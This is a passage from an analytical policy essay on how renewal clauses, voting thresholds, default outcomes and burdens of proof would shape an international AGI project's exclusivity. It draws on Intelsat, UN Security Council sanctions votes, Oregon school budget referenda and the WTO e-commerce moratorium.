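| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None |

The 67.5% is just above two-thirds, so a small sale could take the United States below that threshold. If the reserved equity votes and countries buy one point of the 23%, the United States has exactly two-thirds, and if they buy any more, it needs another voter's support to reach two-thirds.

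A similar sensitivity appears in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026), which models a parliament of 1,000 seats with two parties and some independents. By the paper's formula, a party with 70% of the seats held by parties can pass laws alone under a simple-majority rule until independents take 285 seats. Under a two-thirds rule, it loses that power once independents take 47. The same arithmetic applies to votes under a renewal clause, but the paper's measure of efficiency does not. That measure treats a defeated proposal as lost output, whereas a defeated motion under a renewal clause is itself a decision about exclusivity.

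The result also changes if "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. Companies hold 23% of the equity without votes, so a motion needs 66.7 of the 77 points that can vote, or about 87%. Holders of more than 10.3 points can block it. Non-voting shares therefore favour the default, as absent voters do. Under a default-expire rule, the eight smaller founders, with 15 points, could end exclusivity even if the United States and every country in good standing wanted to renew it.

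One ambiguous phrase could thus give the United States complete control or give eight small investors a veto. A drafter can prevent this by writing each country's voting weight into the treaty and stating the total from which members calculate two-thirds. The drafter would also have to specify how the weights change when new countries join.

### Intelsat's limits on its largest member

Intelsat's founders had a similar problem in 1964. Comsat had a 61% share, while Britain had 8.4% and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Once there was a quorum, Comsat could outvote all the others combined in an ordinary decision.

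For 14 listed matters, including budgets, major contracts and the type of satellite, the UK Treaty Series text required a larger coalition, with combined votes exceeding the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat, the largest member, therefore needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. France and West Germany fell just short, with 12.2%, but Britain and either of them together had enough.

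The 12.5-point margin stopped Comsat from acting alone but left its veto intact, since the other members together held only 39%. The treaty limited the combined initial quotas of later joiners to 17% and reduced everyone else's in proportion, so new members could lower Comsat's share from 61% to no less than about 50.6%.

The founders also had a way to break deadlocks. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters needed to get the first satellites running, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Comsat could then act with fewer partners, though Britain's share alone was still a tenth of a point short. A renewal clause could similarly lower its threshold for a second vote shortly before the deadline, which would make an accidental lapse less likely under default-expire.

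A margin has an advantage over a fixed two-thirds threshold when voting shares can change. With 52% of the votes, the United States would need 14.7 points from others to reach two-thirds, slightly more than Intelsat's 12.5-point margin. With 67.5%, it would reach two-thirds alone, but the margin would still require it to find partners with 12.5% of the votes.

The 1971 agreement changed the voting weights as well as the threshold. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that voting rights followed each member's use of the system, so a member's weight could change without a new negotiation. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

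A member with a 40% cap on its votes can still veto a two-thirds decision if it reaches the cap, because everyone else has only 60%. INTELSAT dealt with this by giving its board two ways to decide matters of substance when it could not reach unanimity. A motion could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule the largest member and two allies. The largest member therefore needed at least three other governors to block a motion.

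Forethought would require six of the nine founders, or all but three, to agree in addition to two-thirds of the votes, which creates more veto players. Intelsat also used an all-but-three threshold, but accepted that number of governors as an alternative to two-thirds of the votes, which left fewer veto players. If the nine founders were the only members of Forethought's board, Intelsat's rule would let six of them renew or terminate exclusivity against American opposition.

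The United States might refuse such a rule at the start. Forethought proposes a US majority because it considers anything less politically unrealistic. At Intelsat, the other members obtained the 1971 rule only after seven years under the earlier one.

### The same veto with opposite defaults

The UN Security Council is a practical test, because its members have used the same veto under both defaults. A substantive resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each of the five can block a resolution alone, as the United States could block a two-thirds motion in Forethought's project.

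In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq without an end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. International lawyers call this a reverse veto, because it prevents the end of a measure instead of its adoption. France, Russia and China came to favour easing the sanctions during the 1990s, but the United States and Britain could keep them in force by withholding consent. The Council lifted most of the embargo only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government.

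UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date either, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed regular renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* (2024) reports that a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year received 13 votes in favor in March 2024, with Russia against and China abstaining. Russia's veto was enough to end the panel, which the Council had renewed unanimously for 14 years. Russia complained that the panel was biased and the sanctions outdated. The American representative replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations.

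Russia could end the panel but not the sanctions, because only the panel had an expiry date. According to South Korea's representative, Russia had proposed a one-year limit on the entire sanctions regime. If the Council had agreed, Russia alone could have ended all the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

Resolution 2231 reversed the effect of the veto. Its drafters wanted Western governments to be able to restore sanctions on Iran even if Russia and China objected. After a complaint, the Council would therefore vote on a motion to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If the motion failed, the old sanctions would return automatically 30 days after the complaint, a procedure known as snapback. The United States, Britain or France could each ensure this by vetoing the motion.

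The procedure's end date was just as important. All the resolution's provisions would terminate on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had already returned. Until then, one Western veto could restore the sanctions, but afterwards restoring them would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

France, Germany and Britain submitted their complaint on 28 August 2025, according to the UN political affairs chief's *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-proliferation* (DiCarlo, 2025). The 30 days ended three weeks before the final date. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that on 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The motion needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

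The default still decided the outcome. If the Council had instead voted on a motion to *restore* the sanctions, and members' preferences had been the same, the nine supporters would have had exactly the number of votes they needed. But Russia or China could have vetoed the motion, leaving Iran's relief in place.

A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records the same result, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Russia's representative then said there had been no snapback and would be none, and Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions null and void.

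The joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* from China, Iran and Russia (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) argues that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. It concludes that, without a valid complaint, Resolution 2231 simply ended on 18 October. A letter published by Iran's Foreign Ministry also cites the United States' attempt to trigger snapback in 2020, after it had left the deal. In Iran's account, the Council confirmed then that the United States no longer had that right.

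Britain replied that a participant needed only to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The wording partly supports this view. Resolution 2231 requires only a notification, and it lists all three European states as participants. But it also lists the United States, and it does not specify whether a participant loses the right to complain by leaving the deal or breaking its terms. An AGI treaty that lets members demand a vote on exclusivity would need to specify whether they lose that right if they leave the treaty or break its terms.

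The resolution also didn't say who should confirm that the sanctions had returned. Nuclear Engineering International quotes an objection that the UN Secretariat, as an administrative body, had no power to declare terminated resolutions back in force. The disagreement continued in mid-2026, when Russia and China tried to stop a meeting on the subject by arguing that the agenda item no longer existed. They lost the vote on the agenda by 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* meeting. The veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, so they could only delay the meeting.

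Russia and China had more success against the panel of experts that was to monitor the restored sanctions on Iran. As with North Korea, the panel's mandate needed renewal, and it was due to expire on 26 September 2026. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that they blocked the American proposal to extend it. The proposal had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) notes that the sanctions themselves remained in force, although Russia and China deny that the sanctions were ever restored.

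The same split could occur in an AGI treaty if the ban continued by default while the inspectors' mandate needed renewal. A veto player that wanted to train models secretly could block the renewal of inspections and leave the ban in place for everyone who still obeyed it. Giving the ban and the inspections the same default and deciding both in a single vote would remove that option.

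## Predicting the bargain each default produces

The vote counts so far cover only two outcomes, keeping exclusivity or ending it. In practice, members would bargain over its terms, such as which training runs the ban covers, how long it lasts and who receives the profits. The default determines what each member gets if the talks fail, and therefore the worst offer that member will accept.

### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

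Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed what happens when one party controls the proposal. In a typical case, a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget puts a single figure to local voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback level that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal call the superintendent an agenda setter. The voters can refuse the figure but can't propose another, so the setter only has to offer something they like at least as much as the fallback.

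The same reasoning applies to exclusivity. Suppose exclusivity is measured on a scale where 0 means anyone may develop AGI, 10 means a full monopoly, and a licensing system is around 3. The project's management drafts the renewal terms and wants 10, but to pass them it needs the vote of one pivotal member, whose ideal is 4. This member cares only about how far the outcome is from 4, and accepts any proposal at least as close to 4 as the reversion state.

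If the reversion state is 0, the member will accept anything up to 8, because 0 and 8 are both four points from its ideal. Management therefore proposes 8 and gets it. If the reversion state is 10, management proposes nothing and keeps 10. The pivotal member would prefer almost any other outcome but cannot put one to a vote. If the reversion state is 3, the member is only one point from its ideal if there is no deal, so it refuses anything above 5.

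Supporters of a monopoly get 8 when the fallback is complete expiry but only 5 when it is milder, even though complete expiry looks like the worst fallback for them. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on a new one, even if a cheaper one would suit all of them better.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the result to "sunset" bills then before the US Congress, which would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years. Many programmes were too important for most legislators to let die. For those, Romer and Rosenthal warned that a fallback of zero could strengthen the agencies that drafted the budgets, and that a fallback above zero would control spending better. A default-expire rule carries the same risk because, if most members dread a lapse,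 whoever drafts the renewal can add terms they would otherwise reject.

The results change if an opponent of the monopoly controls the agenda. Suppose the setter wants 0, perhaps because it has strong AI companies of its own. If the reversion state is 10, which is six points from the pivotal member's ideal, the member will accept 0, which is only four points away. A default-continue rule then produces open development. If the reversion state is 0, the setter only has to wait. If it is 3, the setter can't get the member to accept anything lower.

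A supermajority rule makes two members pivotal. Suppose their ideal points are 3 and 6. Moving up the scale from the reversion state requires the consent of the member at 3, and moving down requires the consent of the member at 6. If the reversion state is 0, a setter who wants 10 can now get only 6. If it is 10, a setter who wants 0 can get only 2.

| Reversion state | Simple majority, setter wants 10 | Simple majority, setter wants 0 | Supermajority, setter wants 10 | Supermajority, setter wants 0 |
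|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open development) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 (licensing) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 (full monopoly) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

With a simple majority and a reversion state of 0, the outcome can be anywhere from 0 to 8, depending on who controls the agenda. With a reversion state of 3, it is between 3 and 5. A drafter who doesn't know who will write the proposals can therefore narrow the range of outcomes by choosing a reversion state close to what the pivotal member wants, but has to guess this years in advance. The supermajority restrains both kinds of setter, but it also prevents any change from a reversion state between 3 and 6, because one of the two pivotal members will always oppose it.

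These numbers depend on the assumption that members dislike a point too much exclusivity exactly as much as a point too little. In the bridge example, where voters' preferences are less regular, the deciding voter changes several times as the old bridge improves. The model also assumes a single vote and a setter who knows what everyone wants. Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

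### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good test because its school districts had very different fallbacks, for reasons that had little to do with current needs. State law set each district's fallback at a figure based on its 1916 spending, plus 6% for every year since. A district needed voters' approval to spend more than that. In many districts the 1916 figure was so low that the schools could not open on the fallback alone.

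Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that a school needed about $211 per student to stay open. Districts where the fallback was just below this level proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts where it was just above. The model predicts this because a threat to close the schools is credible only if the fallback can't keep them open. Some districts did close their schools for several months after voters refused a budget.

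The setters were less skilful than those in the model. A setter who knew the voters' preferences would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed their budgets at the first attempt. Another 25 succeeded at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Setters generally didn't make large concessions after losing. Of the 42 districts that voted a second time, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for more and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rises, and some opponents change sides, as closure approaches. An AGI project might likewise keep proposing the same renewal terms and rely on the approaching deadline to win approval, but this works only if the treaty leaves time for several votes.

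A later change in the law provides a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon's fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited how much setters could use the fallback as a threat. Because the fallback changed within the same state, existing differences between districts are a less likely explanation.

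The evidence that a setter always pushes for the maximum is more mixed. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) studied 544 New York districts and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that both voters' characteristics and school boards' decisions affected spending in Oregon between 1981 and 1986. For a renewal clause, the safest inference is that a worse fallback strengthens whoever writes the proposal. The size of the effect could be very different among a few governments, which can make counter-offers.

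### Holding out for a payment

Governments can also trade their votes for money, contracts, access to the project's models or concessions on unrelated matters. Suppose renewal must be unanimous and is worth 10 to one member and 90 to the others combined. If that one member refuses, exclusivity expires and everyone gets nothing.

If the two sides split the total gain of 100 evenly, each ends up with 50. The single member already receives 10 from the renewal, so the others have to pay it 40, which leaves them with 50 of their 90. They would pay up to 90 rather than lose the renewal, and the even split is only a convenient assumption about where they settle.

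The payment also depends on the others bargaining as a single party. If ten members each valued renewal at 10 and bargained as equals, an even split would leave each with the 10 it gets from renewal anyway, and nobody would be paid. A member can charge 40 only when the other nine have settled among themselves and need only its signature. Every member therefore has a reason to sign last, and if several wait too long, exclusivity can lapse even though all ten wanted to keep it.

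Under a default-continue rule, the same member has no such leverage. If it refuses to cooperate, exclusivity continues, the others keep their 90 and it keeps its 10. It could threaten to vote for termination, but it would lose 10 if termination passed, and under a unanimity rule the others can block the motion.

A single member can again demand payment for its vote when members want to *end* exclusivity and termination must be unanimous. Suppose outside development has become safe, and ending the monopoly is worth 90 to the others and 10 to this member. It can demand 40 for its consent. Unanimity lets any member hold out against whichever change requires a vote, so the default determines when members can demand payment. A lower threshold removes this bargaining power from any member whose vote the others don't need. Under a two-thirds rule and Forethought's voting weights, the United States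 would keep it through its veto.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

The analysis so far has treated each negotiation separately. But if a decision stays in force until members change it, it is also the starting point for the next negotiation, and members will bargain with that in mind.

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and payments to themselves. Discretionary spending on the public good stops unless the parties renew it, while mandatory spending continues until they change it. The mandatory rule leads to more spending on the public good. Judged in advance, it is also better for both parties if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart. A party that expects to lose power soon has reason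 to value spending that its successor can't simply let lapse. In an AGI project, the same argument favours a budget for shared safety research that continues by default.

A moving default can do serious harm when members may need to reverse their decisions. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models players whose preferences shift with events and who need each other's consent to change policy. In an AGI treaty between two blocs, one more cautious than the other, reassuring evidence might make both want to lift a ban for the moment. The cautious bloc may still refuse, because the other bloc could veto the ban's return if worse evidence appeared later. If the ban had already ended, the less cautious bloc might refuse to restore it in a dangerous year, fearing that it could never get the ban lifted again.

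In a numerical example from Dziuda and Loeper (2011), an earlier version of the paper, the two players on average favour the same policy, although one favours it only slightly. Their current preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote differently in 77%. When their preferences are a little further apart, they vote differently in more than 90% of periods. Players who expect disagreement also expect the default to last, so they have more reason to defend it, which causes further disagreement. As the players become very patient, policy can stop responding to events.

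An automatic sunset clause breaks this link. If exclusivity ends every five years whatever the members decided last time, voting for it binds them for only five years, and voting against it does not worsen anyone's position at the next renewal. In the model, the players then vote according to their current preferences. The clause has to be automatic because, if members must agree each time whether to attach an end date, they will bargain over that too.

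A fixed default is not always better, though. If dangerous and safe periods each last a long time, the best default differs between them, and Dziuda and Loeper find cases in which a moving default does slightly better than a fixed one. Similarly, Bowen, Chen and colleagues find in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* that making all government spending expire or making all of it continue is usually inefficient, but that sunset provisions or terms that depend on circumstances can correct this. A treaty could let exclusivity expire in ordinary conditions but continue while an agreed danger signal was present. Someone would then have to certify the signal, which would give members a new appointment to fight over.

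The voting threshold also matters. Under a simple majority, one pivotal player can always reverse the policy later, so it has no reason to defend a default it doesn't currently like. In Dziuda and Loeper (2018), *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, the distortion grows with the degree of consensus the rules require and with the volatility of the environment. AI development is volatile, and proposals for an AGI project usually require broad consent.

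Unequal thresholds meant to protect exclusivity can make it rarer. In another example from the 2011 version, three players choose between policies that can stand for open development and exclusivity. Under a simple majority, open development is in place 69% of the time. If a majority can introduce exclusivity but only a unanimous vote can end it, open development would fall to 55% if players treated each vote in isolation. When players look ahead, however, open development is in place 99.96% of the time, because the middle player hardly ever agrees to exclusivity that it might not be able to end.

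This long-run figure applies if members can switch back and forth. A treaty that began with exclusivity might keep it for a long time before everyone agreed to end it. The example is more relevant to restoring exclusivity after a lapse, and perhaps to founding the project at all, since governments may refuse to join a monopoly that is easy to enter but almost impossible to end.

Parties can still reach agreement when the default moves. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who repeatedly divide a good and can commit themselves to a demand at a small cost. If their demands clash, they lose that period's good. Patient players can reach nearly equal and efficient divisions when past agreements set the default, but they demand everything when events outside their control set it. Pei proves that such outcomes are possible, not that players will reach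 them. The model also assumes stable preferences and a divisible good, which fits the project's profits better than the ban. A treaty might therefore sensibly let profit shares carry over from one period to the next and give exclusivity a fixed fallback.

### Several votes before one deadline

Members approaching a deadline might hold a series of votes, each of which changes what happens if the next one fails. For example, they could first agree on a six-month extension, then use its terms as the starting point for a longer deal. This gives an agenda setter much more power than a single vote does. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that, under a broad condition, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even if the voters foresee every step.

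*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, a 2022 working paper by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, gives an example that can be translated to an AGI treaty. Three members start with licensing as the default, and the agenda setter wants a permanent monopoly. Two other packages, A and B, combine different bans with different divisions of the profits. The setter first proposes A, which a majority prefers to licensing, then B, which another majority prefers to A, and finally the monopoly, which a third majority prefers to B. All three proposals pass, even though all three members prefer licensing to the monopoly.

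Two of the three members vote for A in the first round, even though they know it leads to the permanent monopoly. If they rejected A, the setter would still have two votes left, enough to get from licensing to B, and they prefer the permanent monopoly to B.

The trick fails on the simple scale from 0 to 10. Once the default reaches the pivotal member's ideal of 4, no majority will support moving it higher. It works when members are also bargaining over money or several other issues, because the setter can then assemble a different majority at each step. If the setter can offer side payments, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. The result extends to higher thresholds as long as no single voter has a veto. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, the American veto would therefore protect the United States against another setter, but the smaller members have no veto and would be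 unprotected if the United States controlled the agenda.

A fixed deadline also helps the setter. Ali and colleagues compare their result with earlier models in which members can reopen the question forever, and the setter's power is severely limited as a result. A drafter could reduce the danger by allowing only one or two renewal proposals and keeping money out of them. But Oregon's districts often needed several attempts, and a strict limit would make exclusivity more likely to lapse because someone had misjudged the first offer.

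### The e-commerce moratorium

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a long record of renewals under a default-expire rule with a veto for every member. In May 1998, its members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Examples include downloading a film, updating business software and sending a design file abroad (OECD, *Digital trade at a crossroads*, 2026). The promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, was temporary from the start. Members had to renew it by consensus, usually at ministerial conferences about every two years (Jose, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026).

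The moratorium lapsed twice in its early years, after the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003. Nobody had set out to end it, but ministers could not agree on other matters and so failed to renew it. Members restored it retrospectively in 2001, and restored it again in 2004. The lapses did little harm because no government rushed to impose duties in the meantime. If an AGI ban lapsed for two years, developers could use the time to train models that no later decision could undo.

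The early renewals were not very controversial, since few products were traded digitally and governments gave up little by making the promise. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to see the moratorium as a loss of tariff revenue and of freedom to set their own policies. Its supporters also had more to lose from a lapse. The holdout arithmetic predicts harder bargaining as a result, because a refusal is worth more when the other side has more at stake.

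At the 2022 conference in Geneva, a group that included India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block renewal of the moratorium. Members agreed to continue it only in the final days, and for the first time their decision set an expiry date, 31 March 2024, unless they extended it. They also agreed to revive the WTO's work programme on e-commerce and intensify discussions about the moratorium's scope, definition and impact. Jose describes the moratorium and the work programme as linked, because members can make their consent to one conditional on the other. In 2024, members agreed that both would end at the next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and the text no longer mentioned a possible renewal.

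The critics thus gained from their power to refuse, as the model predicts, but an end date and more talks are hard to compare with a payment of 40 out of 100. Jose also calls renewal a recurring point of leverage in wider negotiations, so the critics may have won some of their concessions in other deals.

The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors had proposed a permanent moratorium that explicitly covered the content of a transmission as well as the data carrying it. Brazil, and separately a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, wanted to extend the moratorium only until the following conference and continue the work programme. During the talks, the United States reduced its demand to an extension until the end of 2030, with a review after four years. India and South Africa stopped insisting that the moratorium expire.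 Brazil and Türkiye insisted on a two-year extension.

Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports that the conference ended after four days without agreement on how long to extend the moratorium, and quotes the chair as saying "we ran out of time". The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members supported the extension to 2030 and that Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the moratorium's first expiry since 1998, but it had also lapsed after Seattle and Cancún. This was the first lapse to result from a dispute about the moratorium itself.

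That dispute was about when members would next have to negotiate, since neither side was asking for the moratorium to end. The United States argued that businesses needed predictability. A term of almost five years would also have made critics wait longer than a two-year term for their next chance to demand concessions. The problem with a negotiated sunset is that once the length of the term is open, members bargain over their future bargaining positions. An AGI treaty could fix the length at the start: "Each renewal lasts five years. A motion to renew may not change this period or deal with any other subject."

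The agenda-setter model explains the breakdown less well. If the United States had known exactly what Brazil and Türkiye would accept, under the model it would have offered that and avoided the lapse. It also didn't have sole control of the proposals, since others submitted their own. The mild fallback probably made compromise less urgent. Jose expects few countries to impose duties immediately, because they are hard to collect. Members of an AGI project would have more reason to fear a lapse, which should push them harder towards a deal but would also let a holdout demand more.

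Supporters of the moratorium then began to arrange one among fewer members. During the conference, 67 members had agreed to apply a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves on an interim basis, including a ban on duties that they expect to be permanent. PwC (2026), which counts 66, puts their share of world trade at about 70%. On 2 April the United States and several others offered each other a temporary moratorium. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports this as a move to pressure countries that had not signed. By May, 23 members had joined a statement promising not to charge one another duties from 8 May. Both arrangements use the broad definition that includes content, which not all WTO members had accepted.

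At a meeting that month, Türkiye announced that it would no longer block a temporary extension. The smaller agreements may have contributed, since a veto gives less leverage when the other members can get most of what they want without the holdout, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it. In July, members were still looking for a decision they could all accept.

Supporters of an exclusive AGI developer would find it harder to proceed without a holdout. Countries that promise not to tax each other's software gain from the promise even if others stay outside, but a ban on AGI development loses much of its purpose if one capable country refuses to join. Under a default-expire rule, such a country could demand large concessions for its vote. Supporters could let exclusivity lapse and rebuild it among willing countries, but this would not much reduce what the holdout could demand.

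## Assigning the burden of proof

At a renewal vote, many governments would be unsure whether outside development was still too dangerous, although bargaining models assume that members know what they want. The treaty would have to settle whether that doubt counts toward renewal or expiry. Drafters usually call this the burden of proof, but the phrase covers several separate choices.

### Four choices behind one phrase

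The *default outcome* is what happens if the members take no decision. The *duty to produce evidence* is the duty to put documents, test results and witnesses before the voters. The *duty to persuade*, which is the burden of proof in the strict sense, determines who loses if the voters are still unconvinced after hearing everything. The *strength of proof* is how sure the voters have to be, for example "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt".

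A clause can expire by default and still favour continuation. For example:

"Exclusivity ends on 31 December 2035 unless a majority of the members renews it. The members shall renew it unless the evidence shows that development outside the project has become safe."

If a war or a boycott prevents the meeting, exclusivity ends, so this is a default-expire rule. But if the members meet and the evidence is thin, the second sentence requires them to renew. Opponents of the monopoly then have to prove that outside development is safe, although nobody outside the project may legally do the frontier training needed to prove it. Exclusivity could therefore last for decades, even though supporters call the clause a sunset.

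A treaty could also do the reverse, letting exclusivity continue until the members terminate it but requiring them to terminate it unless the project shows every five years that outside development is still too dangerous. The monopoly would then continue if a review meeting were cancelled, but if the meeting took place and the members were left in doubt about the danger, they would have to end it.

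Governments can ignore instructions about the burden of proof more easily than judges can. The wording matters most if an independent body must report whether the proof is sufficient, or if a member that loses the vote can take the decision to arbitration.

How much the burden of proof matters depends on how strong the proof must be. In the table, the members share one estimate of the probability that outside development is still too dangerous, and the side with the burden of proof must make them 75% sure.

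| Estimated chance that outside development is too dangerous | Project must prove danger | Opponents must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Exclusivity continues | Exclusivity continues |
| 60% | Exclusivity ends | Exclusivity continues |
| 20% | Exclusivity ends | Exclusivity ends |

If the members put the probability of danger anywhere between 25% and 75%, the result depends entirely on who has the duty to persuade. If they only had to be more than 50% sure, that duty would matter only when they thought danger and safety exactly equally likely. Voting thresholds produce a similar pattern, but they set how many members must be convinced, whereas the required strength of proof sets how convinced each member must be.

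### Rival satellites and Intelsat's Article XIV(d)

Intelsat's members had to make these choices when they replaced their interim treaty and settled their old dispute over separate satellite systems. Under the compromise, Article XIV(d) of INTELSAT, a member planning a separate international system had to supply "all relevant information" and consult the Assembly of Parties before going ahead. The Assembly, where each state had one vote, then had six months to give its findings on whether the system was technically compatible with Intelsat's, whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", and whether members could still reach one another directly through Intelsat.

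The rival's sponsors clearly had the duty to produce evidence. It was less clear who had the duty to persuade, because the Assembly needed two-thirds of the votes cast for any decision of substance. If 90 states voted, 50 for a finding of no harm and 40 against, the motion would fall short of the 60 votes it needed, but a motion to find harm would also fail, with only 40. The article did not specify what would happen then.

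This gap mattered to the United States because of an offer it had made in October 1970. It hoped that European governments would help pay for the American space programme after Apollo. In return, it was prepared to launch their communications satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding, even if the United States had voted against the satellite. Europe was still trying to develop its own launcher. If a split vote counted as no finding, the United States might have to launch a rival satellite it considered harmful to Intelsat.

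In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, explained the two readings to the president of Comsat (*Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). In his talks with the Europeans, Johnson had assumed that without a specific recommendation there would be no finding, positive or negative. Comsat had read the draft the same way. But the US delegation and other important delegations held that a rival's sponsors had to persuade two-thirds of the Assembly that the rival would do no significant harm, and that failing to do so automatically counted as a negative finding.

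Johnson adopted the delegation's reading. With 90 states voting, 31 opponents would be enough for a negative finding, instead of the 60 needed under the other reading. Comsat does not seem to have objected. A covering memorandum shows that Johnson had used language supplied by the company's president, with slight changes. The stricter reading protected the system that Comsat managed and partly owned.

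In the letter, Johnson also predicted that any proposal with both European and American support would get a two-thirds majority, but saw only "the remotest possibility" of one if the United States objected on grounds of harm. On that forecast, the United States would in practice have had a veto, despite having only one vote. Johnson wanted the treaty or its negotiating record to remove the ambiguity, but the final article did not provide for a split vote.

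### How rivals met their burden

According to Schwartz, the sponsor of a separate international system had to prove that the system would cause neither technical interference nor significant economic harm. Yet by the mid-1980s, members had submitted six such systems, and Intelsat had found that none would do significant harm.

*Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, a law thesis (Hadar, 1991), is the main record of these cases. In the earliest, in December 1973, the Assembly considered Marisat, an American system for ships. It accepted that nobody could assess the economic impact precisely, because Intelsat had no firm plans for a maritime service. It nevertheless found that no significant harm "need be expected". The gap in the evidence counted in the sponsor's favour, which was the opposite of what Washington's reading of the article required.

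Some of the approvals were easy to defend. Intelsat estimated that Arabsat, a system for the Arab states, would cost it about $9 million in revenue between 1983 and 1989, out of $3.3 billion. The first European system, approved in 1979, would mostly carry calls that already travelled over land, and would take about $0.5 million in television revenue in 1983.

Three years later, the Europeans asked to expand their system. Intelsat's Director General called this a major change from what they had described in 1979 and would not support a finding of no significant harm. After strong pressure from the European members, the Assembly approved the expansion anyway. As with Marisat, the monopoly's lack of plans helped its rival. The board reasoned that Intelsat was still working out its own role in business services and would need about five years to provide suitable satellites.

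When Algeria asked to use a Soviet system in 1980, the Director General warned that a series of losses, each acceptable on its own, could together weaken Intelsat. The Assembly approved the request but took no concrete step to define cumulative harm. It did not decide to consider the combined effect of rivals until 1985.

By then, American policy had changed. In 1981 the State Department was still protecting Intelsat through domestic licensing. *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* (Rein and Frank, 1989) explains that the department told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let American domestic satellites serve nearby countries only where Intelsat could not provide the service or where using it would be clearly uneconomical or impractical. A lower price alone did not meet this test, and in 1988 a federal appeals court set aside a licence for a service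 to Jamaica because the FCC had justified it only by price.

This test was stricter than Article XIV(d)'s and enforceable in court, but the government did not apply it to the new private systems. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international systems were in the national interest. In July 1985 the FCC authorised the first of them on condition that they stayed out of the public telephone network and completed Intelsat's consultation. The duty to persuade the Assembly had not formally changed, but the United States, which had insisted on it, was now sponsoring Intelsat's rivals.

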